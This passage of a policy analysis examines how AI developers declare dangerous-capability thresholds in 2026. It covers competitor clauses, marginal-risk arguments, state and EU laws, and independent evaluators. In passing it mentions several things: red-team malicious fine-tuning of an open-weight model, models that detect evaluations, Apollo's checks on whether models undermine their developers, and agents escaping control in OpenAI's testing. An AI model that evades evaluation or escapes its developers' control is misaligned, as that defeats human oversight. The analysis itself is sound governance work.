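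But a warning can be true even if the developer who gives it would gain from the resulting rule. If an open-weight model can help people make weapons, the rule is meant to burden that model's developer, even if competitors profit. The charge is a good reason for outsiders to check a declaration, but not to assume it is false. The events of summer 2026 also weaken the charge as an account of Anthropic's conduct. When the government acted on the danger, Anthropic lost its best product for 18 days and argued that Fable 5 had done nothing that older models and a Chinese open-weight model could not do.

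The charge that these declarations are advertising is partly right. Anthropic has written that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model and "all but the most skilled human security experts". A security company would read that as a recommendation. Anthropic also risks little by making the claim, because few outsiders can test a model that only vetted partners may use.

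Even so, the most dangerous abilities are poor advertising when most readers can't buy them. Anthropic could have sold Fable 5 more easily by publishing the same impressive results and leaving biology open. Declarations probably do bring in some business, particularly from governments and security teams, but if they are advertising, it is hard to see why a company would also block harmless biology questions, such as those about caterpillars.

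### Which costs could a silent company avoid?

A company that stayed silent but used the same safeguards would still pay most of the costs in this section:

| Cost | Would a silent company with the same safeguards bear it? |
|---|---|
| Computing power and staff for filters and monitoring | Yes |
| Wrongful refusals and complaints about stored data | Yes |
| Smaller market and later release | Yes, if it limited access as strictly |
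| Suspension after a safeguard failure | Possibly, though it might attract less attention |
| Preparing a public finding and defending it against critics | Mostly no |
| Legal risk from failing to meet the duties of a declared level | Mostly no |

Declaring a threshold reached carries a legal risk because California now requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks. Once a company declares, anyone can look up the safeguards its framework requires and ask whether they are in place. xAI's framework has no named levels, so a regulator would find it much harder to show that xAI had failed to comply.

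Developers that declare nothing do not seem to have lost much either. Critics attacked xAI for releasing Grok 4 without safety results, and the company published a model card the following month. Z.ai published no frontier safety framework and gained a well-known user when its rivals' models refused to help. Graphistry's researchers suggested that Z.ai might have trained GLM-5.2 illegally on the outputs of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, but that accusation is unrelated to its missing findings. A serious attack traced to a model whose developer had declared nothing could quickly change this.

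Most of a developer's losses from declaring thus appear to come from the safeguards, as in the two-company model. The main benefit of not declaring is probably the freedom to add fewer or weaker safeguards. A company that hasn't declared can block fewer requests, release sooner and loosen its filters when customers complain, and outsiders have no declared level to judge these choices by.

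## Do declarations lead rivals to declare too, or to conclude that their own models are below the threshold?

AI developers have copied each other's safety frameworks, but there is little sign that any declared a threshold reached because a rival had. A simpler explanation for the order of the declarations is that their models became capable at about the same time. Rivals' behaviour has had a clearer effect on what companies demand of themselves. Some have written rules that let them relax their own requirements if others are less careful, and some have defended a release by arguing that it adds little to what people can already get.

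### Who followed whom?

Anthropic made its first declaration in May 2025, OpenAI in July 2025 and Meta in April 2026. The later companies may have been following the earlier ones, but the order would be the same if no company had influenced another and their models had reached similar capability levels at different times.

The capability of OpenAI's own models explains the timing of its declaration better than imitation of Anthropic does. In March 2025 METR quoted OpenAI's finding that models like its deep research tool were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats. In April OpenAI wrote that its case for safety would soon depend on safeguards. Both statements came before Anthropic's declaration, and the safeguards that OpenAI switched on in July probably took more than two months to build. Anthropic's example may still have made OpenAI's decision easier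 by showing that a company could make such a declaration about its best model and keep selling it.

Meta's declaration came eleven months after Anthropic's, and capability explains most of that gap too. Llama 4 was probably too weak to need a high rating, and Muse Spark was the first Meta model to score about as well in biology as the leading American models. Capability doesn't explain why Meta published its finding for Muse Spark but not for Llama 4. One possible reason is that California's law on safety frameworks applied by then.

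Another possible reason is the way Meta now tests. Under its April framework, Meta picks a "reference class" of comparable models, including other companies', runs its evaluations on them and reports the results. Its staff therefore knew that Muse Spark did about as well as GPT-5.4, which OpenAI treated as High, and a lower rating would have been awkward to defend. But the comparison also included Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google had found to be below even its alert threshold, so Meta could have used it to support either rating.

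If a developer cited a rival's finding as a reason for its own, that would be much better evidence of influence than dates are. Google comes closest. A footnote in its April 2026 framework links to Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks, but it doesn't mention what either company found in a particular model. As of early November 2026, no developer appeared to have publicly cited a rival's declaration in support of its own. The lack of citations is weak evidence against influence, because a company would rather point to its own tests than admit that a competitor had prompted it.

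The companies that did not declare are more informative. xAI published its card for Grok 4 in August 2025, after Anthropic and OpenAI had declared. xAI called the model's biology expert-level but did not declare that it had reached a threshold. Google reported an alert for biological weapons the same month, but in November it gave a newer and mostly better model a lower status. If declarations spread easily, they should have spread to these two companies, whose models were close to the declared ones.

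The suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 doesn't seem to have scared rivals into calling their models harmless either. In July Meta wrote that it could not rule out high risk in cybersecurity, and in September OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as Critical. xAI did become more reassuring that summer, but it had been moving that way since 2025, so the suspension is unlikely to be the cause.

### The frameworks did spread

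Imitation is well documented for the frameworks themselves. Anthropic published the first one and has written that it hoped to give others an example to draw on. By March 2025, twelve companies had a framework and four more had joined the Seoul commitments. METR found that most of the frameworks shared the same main components, such as capability thresholds, protection of model weights and rules for updating the framework.

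Laws can also extend a framework's influence to companies that would never have copied it voluntarily. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of Anthropic's policy by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that company frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. xAI revised its framework to comply with the California law. The revised version keeps the form that Anthropic started but still sets no capability level at which xAI would have to declare anything.

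Companies may also copy each other's retreats from safety commitments. In March 2025 METR counted seven frameworks with conditions for halting development, including those of Anthropic and Meta. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause without adequate safeguards in February 2026. About six weeks later, Meta changed its required response at the critical level from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations". The order alone doesn't prove that Anthropic influenced Meta, and Meta's change log doesn't mention Anthropic. But anyone who takes the order of the declarations as evidence that companies influence each other for the better should also take these retreats as evidence that the influence can be harmful.

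### What the competitor clauses allow

A competitor clause is a passage in a framework that lets the developer relax its requirements in view of what rivals have released or may release. The four main American frameworks differ a good deal on this point:

| Framework | What rivals must do | What the company may then do | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Release a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Adjust its own requirements | Confirm that the risks have changed; announce the adjustment; avoid a meaningful rise in overall risk; stay more protective |
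| Google, April 2026 | Offer similar models to the public with weak safeguards or weak security | Count the risk added by its own release as lower; lower its recommended security | The usual internal review |
| Meta, April 2026 | No explicit clause | | |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Develop comparable models without strong protections | Go ahead without meeting its recommendations for the industry | Publish an analysis of rivals, benefits and its own lobbying for regulation; get extra approval if the argument plays a major role |

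OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* has the most conventional clause. If a rival releases such a system, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements, subject to the four conditions in the table. The clause applies only after an actual release, so OpenAI can't invoke it merely because it expects a competitor to be careless. The condition about overall risk is the weak point, because if a dangerous model is already available without safeguards, OpenAI could argue that almost nothing it does would add meaningfully to the total.

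Google compares its models with others as part of its ordinary release decision, rather than under a separate clause. It reasons that if other public models are as capable and have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". Google also says its security may be adequate if it matches what others apply to similar models, and argues that its recommended security levels will have little social value unless the whole field adopts them. Several companies could each follow this rule by matching the others, whether the shared standard was high or low.

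Google sensibly limits the argument by listing other companies' models as a factor when it weighs misuse, but not when it weighs whether to deploy a model that might escape human control. An attacker who can't use one company's model may well turn to another's, but a rival's uncontrollable model doesn't make Google's own safer.

The definitions in Meta's first framework had an effect similar to a competitor clause, though the framework had no explicit one. A model counted as high or critical risk according to how far it would "uniquely enable" an attack, and a model can hardly do that if an equally good one is available elsewhere. According to Meta's change log, the framework also covered only models that "exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", so a model that equalled its rivals fell outside it. This may be why Meta gave Llama 4 no risk level, though that is a guess.

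The April 2026 version removed both problems. Its test is whether a model could "substantially contribute" to an attack, which a model can do even if others could too. But rivals' models can still affect the result through the trials that measure uplift. Meta compares people who have its model with a control group that has existing resources, including existing AI models. If the control group uses a free model that is as good as Meta's, the trial will show no uplift even if both models help a great deal. In October Meta moved to a third framework, which may treat the question differently.

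### Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0

Anthropic's change was the most controversial because it had promised the most. GovAI describes the original promise as a commitment to pause development and deployment if Anthropic could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. That promise applied regardless of what other developers did. In version 3.0, Anthropic makes recommendations for the whole industry but writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

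Its reason is that if one company paused alone, less careful developers might take the lead, and the company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

The new policy still contains promises about competitors, and some of them make Anthropic stricter:

- If Anthropic is clearly in the lead with a highly capable model, it will delay as long as necessary to make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
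- If all competitors with such models can make that case, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it does.
- If a competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to catch up, but won't necessarily delay.

"Highly capable" here refers to automating AI research, so a finding about biological weapons doesn't trigger either promise to delay. The list also omits the most worrying case, in which a careless competitor is close behind, so Anthropic promises no delay there. The promise in the second item requires strong evidence about every competitor, so a single rival that can't or won't show that its model is safe releases Anthropic from that promise, even if the rival's model is in fact safe.

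In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an online discussion of the change, one commenter called the move from an unconditional to a conditional policy "massive" and argued that if Anthropic had always meant its promise to depend on others, it could have written that from the start. That is a fair complaint about the promise, but it doesn't show that the old policy was better, since a pause that hands the lead to less careful companies could make things worse. Anthropic made clear in April that it remained free to pause in other cases too, and in the July 2026 version it added that it would "strongly consider pausing" in them. That wording leaves the decision to Anthropic and gives outsiders nothing to enforce.

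Under the new policy, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its existing biology safeguards regardless of what other companies do. The policy's looser terms apply to future models, for which adequate protection may be much more expensive.

### Has anyone used a clause?

An open use of OpenAI's clause should be easy to recognise, because OpenAI promised to acknowledge it publicly. OpenAI moved in the opposite direction with GPT-5.3-Codex and Astra, adding safeguards after both findings. Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust would have to approve any decision that relied heavily on rivals' behaviour, and the company would publish its reasoning in a risk report, possibly with redactions. Google could rely on its version without telling anyone, because it has not promised to announce doing so.

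OpenAI's clause may not last in its present form. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework after Astra neared the critical cyber threshold, and that its new monitoring added about 20 per cent in computing overhead. *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* (Maundrill, 2026) also describes the changes as making the framework stronger. But an overhead of that size gives OpenAI a good reason to care whether its rivals take it on too, and it will be tempted to keep some way of relaxing the rules if they don't.

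A company can also use the argument without an exception clause. In April 2026, xAI played down the cyber risk of Grok 4.20 on the grounds that the model did not exceed the current frontier. xAI had no published capability threshold to relax, so it needed no exception.

### How an unrated release becomes the baseline

How much risk a release adds depends on the starting point, and an open-weight release can shift that point permanently:

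1. Developer A publishes a model's weights without a finding about biological weapons.
2. People download copies. A can't recall them, so the model's abilities are now available to anyone with suitable hardware.
3. Developer B tests its own model against A's and finds that it is only slightly more helpful to an attacker.
4. B concludes that it adds little, and publishes its weights too.
5. Developer C compares its model with B's.

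Nobody in this sequence has to measure how dangerous A's model was. B's statement that its own model was "only slightly more capable" reassures people because A published no rating. If A had rated its model high risk, the same statement would alarm them. Even if B is honest, anyone who later compares a model with B's will be relying indirectly on A's model, and A didn't know how dangerous that model was.

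Fixed baselines such as OpenAI's and Google's protect against this, at least when a company decides whether its model has reached a threshold. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic compared what people could achieve with its model to what they could achieve with the online resources available in 2023. In both cases, it assumed they had funding and up to a year, but no expertise at the start. A new open-weight model doesn't change any of these comparisons. It can still affect the later decision about whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and Google and Anthropic both allow for it at that stage.

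### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

OpenAI made the most careful public use of marginal-risk reasoning before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. In OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, Eric Wallace and his colleagues tried to make the model as dangerous as they could by training it further on chosen material, a method they call malicious fine-tuning.

For biology, they collected tasks related to creating a threat and trained the model on them with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, while letting it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it to solve hacking puzzles while letting it write and run code. They then compared the resulting versions with closed models and other open-weight models.

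One of the study's two arguments for the release is that the fine-tuned gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that OpenAI had rated below High in both areas. This argument would hold even if no rival had published any weights, but it depends on OpenAI having rated o3 correctly. The comparison is less reassuring than it first appears, because OpenAI had described models of o3's generation as close to the biology threshold, and it treated the slightly stronger ChatGPT agent as High only three weeks before the study came out.

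The other argument is that, compared with existing open-weight models, gpt-oss might slightly increase what people could do in biology but did not substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI wrote that the results together contributed to its decision to publish the weights. The decision did not rely on the competitor clause, because the framework has no requirements for a model below High that OpenAI would have needed to relax.

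Once OpenAI published the weights, gpt-oss became part of the baseline. The next developer can compare its model with gpt-oss, which already includes any small increase that OpenAI allowed, and report only another small increase.

### Ten small steps

An invented example shows how these increases could add up. Suppose a small group trying to make a biological weapon has a 2 per cent chance of success with today's tools. Ten developers then publish open-weight models one after another, and each model raises the chance by a quarter over the best earlier one. Suppose also that everyone agrees that an increase is substantial if it at least doubles the chance.

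| Release | Chance of success (per cent) | Compared with the previous release | Compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | | |
| First | 2.5 | 1.25 times | 1.25 times |
| Second | 3.1 | 1.25 times | 1.56 times |
| Third | 3.9 | 1.25 times | 1.95 times |
| Fourth | 4.9 | 1.25 times | 2.44 times |
| Fifth | 6.1 | 1.25 times | 3.05 times |
| Tenth | 18.6 | 1.25 times | 9.31 times |

Each of the ten developers can truthfully report that its own model made no substantial difference, even though the group's chance of success has risen more than ninefold. If the baseline had been fixed at the start, the fourth developer and every one after it would have had to report a substantial increase.

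Better testing would not easily reveal the steps. The laboratory trial with 153 novices, described earlier, could have missed a near doubling of the success rate. A trial of that size would almost certainly miss a 25% increase, so each developer could run one in good faith and find no significant difference.

Nobody knows whether real releases add up like this. Some may add no risk, and defences may improve in the meantime. The example shows only that the total risk can be large even when each release is found to add little, and that we can't tell from those findings alone whether the total is large.

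### In defence of marginal reasoning

Withholding a model does not remove a danger that is already public. Suppose the fourth developer in the example keeps its weights private, but another company would publish an equally capable model three months later. With 20 attempts a year, the release raises the expected number of successful attacks by about 0.2 a year, so a three-month delay prevents about 0.05 attacks. It also delays everyone who wanted the model for ordinary work. If no other company would publish such a model for two years, withholding it would prevent about 0.4 attacks, and the case for doing so would be eight times as strong.

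The same reasoning applies to safeguards. If a free model gives an attacker the same help, strict filters on a paid one add very little protection and mostly inconvenience honest biologists. Marginal risk is therefore the right quantity for deciding whether to release a model, provided the developer estimates it honestly.

One limit is that predictions about rivals can become circular. Company A may publish because it expects B to publish soon, while B plans to publish because it expects the same of A. Each forecast is then correct only because the other company made a similar one. OpenAI's clause avoids much of this problem by requiring an actual release. Anthropic's promise to delay when it leads is more exposed to it, because the promise lapses if a competitor is merely likely to catch up soon.

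The other limit is that marginal risk doesn't describe what a model can do. The tenth model in the example gives attackers a great deal of help, even if the ninth gives almost as much. A developer could reasonably release it, but has no good reason to call it harmless. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from other developers' models. Under that rule, Anthropic could cite the risk from rivals' models as a reason to go ahead with its own, but would still have to acknowledge the risk its model poses.

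### Telling honest use from convenience

A developer that uses a marginal-risk argument because it is cheaper than safeguards can give the same written justification as one that has thought hard about the question. Some kinds of evidence would help to tell them apart.

The most useful evidence is a direct comparison of the two models on the dangerous tasks. The developer should name the model it compares with, remove refusals from both, and give them the same tools and training. General scores in coding or science are a poor substitute. OpenAI's gpt-oss study is close to this standard, while xAI's statement about the current frontier is much further from it.

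The developer should report its model's distance from a fixed baseline as well as from the latest rival. In the example, this would have exposed the problem by the fourth release. Adding the baseline takes little work once the tests exist, so a company that publishes only the flattering comparison gives readers reason to be suspicious.

A company should not count its own earlier models as part of the baseline. Otherwise it could publish one model and then use that model to excuse the next. Google's example of a comparison model is explicitly a "non-Google" one, which partly guards against this. xAI, by contrast, judged Grok 4.20 partly by whether it was riskier than previous Groks.

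A rule is also more credible if the company wrote it before it had the test results than if it appears along with a model that needs it to be released. This will be an issue for Meta when it publishes the full report on Muse Spark Open, because it released the weights under a framework that was only days or weeks old. If Meta relied on a comparison with other open-weight models, the report should show what rating Muse Spark Open would have received under the April rules.

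Finally, a company that treats rivals' weak safeguards as a reason to relax its own should also tighten them when rivals' safeguards are strong, as Anthropic at least promises to do in its policy. A company whose comparisons with rivals have only ever led it to lower its own requirements is probably using them as an excuse.

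## What would make the incentives equal?

Incentives would be more equal if staying silent became riskier, if declaring a threshold reached became less burdensome, or if someone outside the company made that finding. Independent tests with published results would do the most, because a company can't benefit from hiding what an outsider has already reported. As of early December 2026, no law required such tests for every strong model. US state laws mainly hold companies to frameworks they wrote themselves, and very little regulation applies to Chinese developers that publish their models' weights.

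### What the laws require

| Law | In force | Must the company test? | What must it publish? | Does an outsider check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | As its own framework provides | Its framework, and a report with each new model | No, but it must report how far outsiders took part |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | As its own framework provides | Much the same | A state office reviews the framework |
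| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Much as in California | Much as in California | Yes, an independent audit of compliance |
| European Union, AI Act | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Yes, including attempts to make the model misbehave | Little; most reports go to the regulator | The regulator may test the model itself |

The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* compares the state laws. California gives a company 15 days to report a critical safety incident and protects employees who disclose problems. New York allows 72 hours, or 24 if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026). Large developers must also send New York a quarterly summary of their assessments of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. This makes it slightly riskier for a developer to stay silent, because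 a state official will have seen some of what it knows.

The fines in California and New York are small for a large developer. California's maximum is 1 million dollars per violation, and New York's is 1 million for the first violation and 3 million for later ones. At its May 2026 sales rate, Anthropic takes in 1 million dollars in about 11 minutes. The European Commission can fine a developer 3 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue or 15 million euros, whichever is more, and for Anthropic 3 per cent would be about 1.4 billion dollars. In the two-company model, L (the loss from being found out) has to be several times the cost of declaring for honesty to be the better choice. Only the European fine could be that large.

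The EU's AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. Signatories choose their own risk tiers, but they send the European AI Office a report on each model before release. They also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed or they can't find anyone qualified.

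The European Commission's list of signatories, published in August 2025, included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, Meta refused to sign, and no major Chinese developer was on the list. Companies that haven't signed must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they do. The Act exempts many open-weight models from its paperwork, but not those with systemic risk, so in principle it covers Muse Spark Open and probably the largest Chinese models too.

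### Why a vague framework is safer in court

Suppose two companies each release a model, and testers find that a third of known jailbreaks work on each. The first company had promised to hold back any model on which more than a fifth worked, so it has broken its own framework and can be fined for that in California. The second had promised to release a model only if it judged the risk acceptable, so it has complied, provided it can show that somebody made that judgement. The first company's lawyers will presumably advise it to write its next framework more like the second's.

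SB 53 does little to prevent this. It requires a framework to describe how the company approaches capability thresholds, but it doesn't set any threshold or require a numerical one. xAI dropped its numerical limits in June 2026, when the law was already in force. The audits in Illinois could have the same weakness, since an auditor who checks compliance can only compare a company's conduct with what it promised. An auditor using Meta's April framework could check whether the model scored above 75 per cent on the hacking puzzles, but one using xAI's would have no number to check.

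California also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This makes it riskier for a company to call a model harmless when its own tests suggest otherwise, but the company can avoid that risk by making no claim about the model's abilities.

The simplest fix would be for the law to specify what every framework must contain, including a measurable threshold for each danger, the burden of proof, and the safeguards required once a model reaches that threshold. Companies could still choose lenient thresholds, but everyone would see them. This would affect xAI most, because it would have to publish the thresholds it says Grok 4.6 is below.

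### Duties that start before any finding

A law can attach duties to facts that a company can't redefine, such as how much computing power it used. The California and New York laws both start to apply at 10^26 operations, and reserve their heaviest duties for companies with more than 500 million dollars in annual revenue. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* explains that New York includes affiliated companies' revenue, and counts the computing power the developer later uses for fine-tuning toward the total.

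If every developer above such a line had to run the same tests, publish the scores and protect its weights, a company would bear those costs whether or not it declared a threshold reached. Declaring would add only the cost of the announcement and of any further safeguards, so c in the two-company model would fall. The state laws do only part of this. They use computing power to determine which companies must have a framework, but when stronger safeguards are due still depends on the company's own finding.

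Congress might go further with the FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, which uses the same 10^26 line. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill would require model cards, independent audits, incident reporting and continuing assessments, with more duties for larger developers. The original bill would also have stopped states from adding their own duties in these areas. On 19 November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, published a summary of a new version that would preserve stricter state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

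The Democrats won both houses of Congress that month, which improves the prospects for new rules. But *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) notes that Trahan's Republican co-author had not accepted the changes, and President Trump has resisted new AI rules. In Utah, a Republican's bill with the same two triggers died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

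Computing power is also a crude measure of danger. DeepSeek's V3 model of December 2024 was among the best open-weight models of its time, but its training computation was only about 3 per cent of the American line and a third of the European one. V3 used 37 billion parameters for each token (a word or part of one), and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. At a standard estimate of six operations per parameter per token, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Later models are probably larger, but training methods also improve. If the computation needed for a given ability halves every eight months, a model that needs 10^26 operations today will need only an eighth of that in two years, and would then fall below a line fixed at today's level.

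A revenue threshold spares start-ups, but it also exempts a small company that publishes a very capable model. Alibaba and Xiaomi would easily exceed the $500 million threshold, while a younger Chinese company might not. Lawmakers could also require the tests for any model that matches last year's leading models on common benchmarks of general ability, however little it cost to train.

### Shared threshold definitions

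OpenAI and Google reached opposite conclusions about GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had similar biology scores, largely because the companies defined the threshold differently. A shared definition would have to specify which attackers count, how much harm counts, which earlier tools form the baseline, and whether the company must prove that the model is safe or only react to proof that it isn't. The burden of proof probably matters most, because in biology it could decide whether nearly every leading model counts as past the threshold or none does.

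If all developers used the same definition of a dangerous-capability threshold, a company could no longer avoid a declaration by rewriting its own threshold, and customers would find it harder to treat a declared model as the only dangerous one. But a company could still run tests too weak to show that its model had reached the threshold, or stay silent if it had.

The Frontier Model Forum could write a definition quickly, since Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Its members know the tests and could share dangerous material in confidence. But they have an interest in a threshold that their current models don't reach, and the Forum can't impose anything on xAI or DeepSeek.

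A public standards body would be more independent. In October 2026 Senator Maria Cantwell proposed that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency, write standards for AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm. According to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, her plan would also have government and outside experts test models continuously, and would require audits before release. Developers would have to give testers the access they need. This is the most complete American proposal because someone other than the developer would set the threshold and do much of the testing. It was still an outline in October, though Cantwell may now chair the Senate committee that would handle it.

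### Outside tests of every strong model

CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute can download any open-weight model and test it without the developer's permission, as CAISI has done with Chinese models. This includes models from companies that have no framework and answer to no American or British regulator. To test closed models, they usually need the developer's cooperation. An order of June 2026 set up a voluntary system for the US government to examine frontier models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Because the system is voluntary, a company that would rather stay silent can decline to take part.

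Under a stronger scheme, the institute would give every strong model the same biology and cyber tests, with the same tools and with refusals removed, and publish a finding for each. Developers could then conceal very little by staying silent, since q, the chance of discovery, would approach 1 for anything the tests can detect. They also couldn't avoid a finding by not testing, because the institute would test the model anyway. Developers that compare a new model with an earlier release would be comparing it with one that had already been rated.

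Developers could still get round the tests. One might submit a weaker version of its model, or improve the model soon after the test. Results can also mislead if the model has learned the test questions or detects that it is being evaluated. Institutes can reduce these problems by keeping the questions secret and retesting the version that customers use. For biology, institutes would also have to leave the dangerous details out of the published finding, so readers would need to trust the institutes' judgement.

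For open-weight models, the result would arrive after people had downloaded copies. It would still be useful, because cloud companies could add filters or refuse to host the model, and buyers could avoid it. To get a result before the release, a government would need the power to delay publication, and it has that power only over companies within its jurisdiction.

The institutes have interests too. The American government treats AI as a contest with China, so a CAISI finding that a Chinese model is dangerous may look like trade policy. The same finding would be much more convincing if it came from several countries' institutes. New York is setting up a centre at Binghamton University that could also serve as a tester. It has 55 million dollars in donations and capital, and will evaluate advanced systems and help to review companies' frameworks.

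### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic with access close to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same promise for his company. The two companies have carried out these promises quite differently.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR staff had started work in its offices. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that they can use much the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk staff, but have no access to customer data, privileged legal communications or, in most cases, the design of the models. METR can publish its conclusions about risk without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic may redact only narrow categories of information fixed in advance, and METR may say publicly if it thinks the redactions are excessive.

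This arrangement comes close to making the finding independent. If METR disagreed with a judgement that a model was below CB-2, it could presumably say so publicly. But six people can't check everything. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, who expects that just reading the internal documents will take up most of the team's time.

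OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo is sending six people for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may remove confidential information from the reports, but can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if it can establish it independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi calls the four organisations good choices but concludes that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised.

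The subject of the assessments matters more here than the access. OpenAI's first assessments cover alignment and the safeguards on models during training and internal use. Apollo, for example, will examine whether models try to undermine their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. This work is valuable, but it won't test whether OpenAI was right to rate one model High in biology or to leave another below that level.

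The evaluators' independence was also in dispute from the start. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, for fear of losing trade secrets. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions, but that it kept the right to approve reports by evaluators it hadn't worked with before. OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve the full text of reports.

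Another problem is who pays the evaluators. Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and pays for its work, although the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cites an open letter in which evaluators argue that no one who does other significant business with a lab should serve as its embedded evaluator. If all large developers paid a levy into a common fund that chose the evaluators, labs would no longer pay their evaluators directly.

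Evaluators also depend on employees being willing to talk to them. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Whoever is right, employees who fear for their jobs will tell evaluators less, so concealed findings are less likely to come out.

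### What has followed from the White House accord?

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence covers more companies than the embedded evaluators do. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. They promised internal controls, a team to check them, an external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to receive the reports. The accord creates no new legal requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

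The accord also does little about declarations. The auditor judges whether a company's controls work, not whether its model has reached a capability threshold. A company could pass the audit and never tell the public what its model can do, because the reports go to its own board. Each company chooses its own auditor, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord sets no common way of testing.

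OpenAI presented its November agreements as carrying out the accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that officials met the signatories on 3 December and announced dates. The companies are to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have their board committees meet by that day. xAI and Meta will be the best test of the accord's reach, because neither had made a public promise on embedded evaluators as specific as Anthropic's. The accord contains no penalty if they don't appoint credible auditors and let them publish, but if they do, it will have achieved something that the state laws have not.

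### Candid findings, untested releases and public contracts

A company's warnings can be used against it in a lawsuit. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, and failed to follow its own policies. It also cites OpenAI's admission to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing.

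*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a court to order changes at OpenAI and take away profits from the practices he objects to. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major lab has identified. OpenAI has a point, since Anthropic and Meta have reported incidents too. But Bonta sued after a real attack on another company, and he also accuses OpenAI of withholding information. Other developers' lawyers may still conclude that it is unwise to write down how dangerous a model is.

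A safe harbour could reduce this fear by preventing courts from accepting a prompt, honest declaration as proof of fault, as long as the company had published its evidence and added the required safeguards. The company would remain liable for ignoring the finding. Similarly, under American law, a victim generally can't use a repair made after an accident to prove negligence. Pilots who report their own unintentional mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA usually avoid a penalty. California's ban on misleading statements already makes an exception for statements made reasonably and in good faith.

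A safe harbour for companies that declare a threshold reached would make declaring easier only by removing the legal risk. Most of the burden of a declaration seems to come from safeguards, which companies would still have to provide. If the protection were too generous, companies would declare that every model had reached the threshold, and readers would learn nothing from another declaration.

Liability for untested releases would target companies that choose not to test. A law could presume a developer at fault if it releases a strong model without adequate tests and the model then contributes to a serious attack. To avoid liability, the developer would have to show that testing would have made no difference. As the two-company example suggests, the liability would have to be large to outweigh the gain from not testing.

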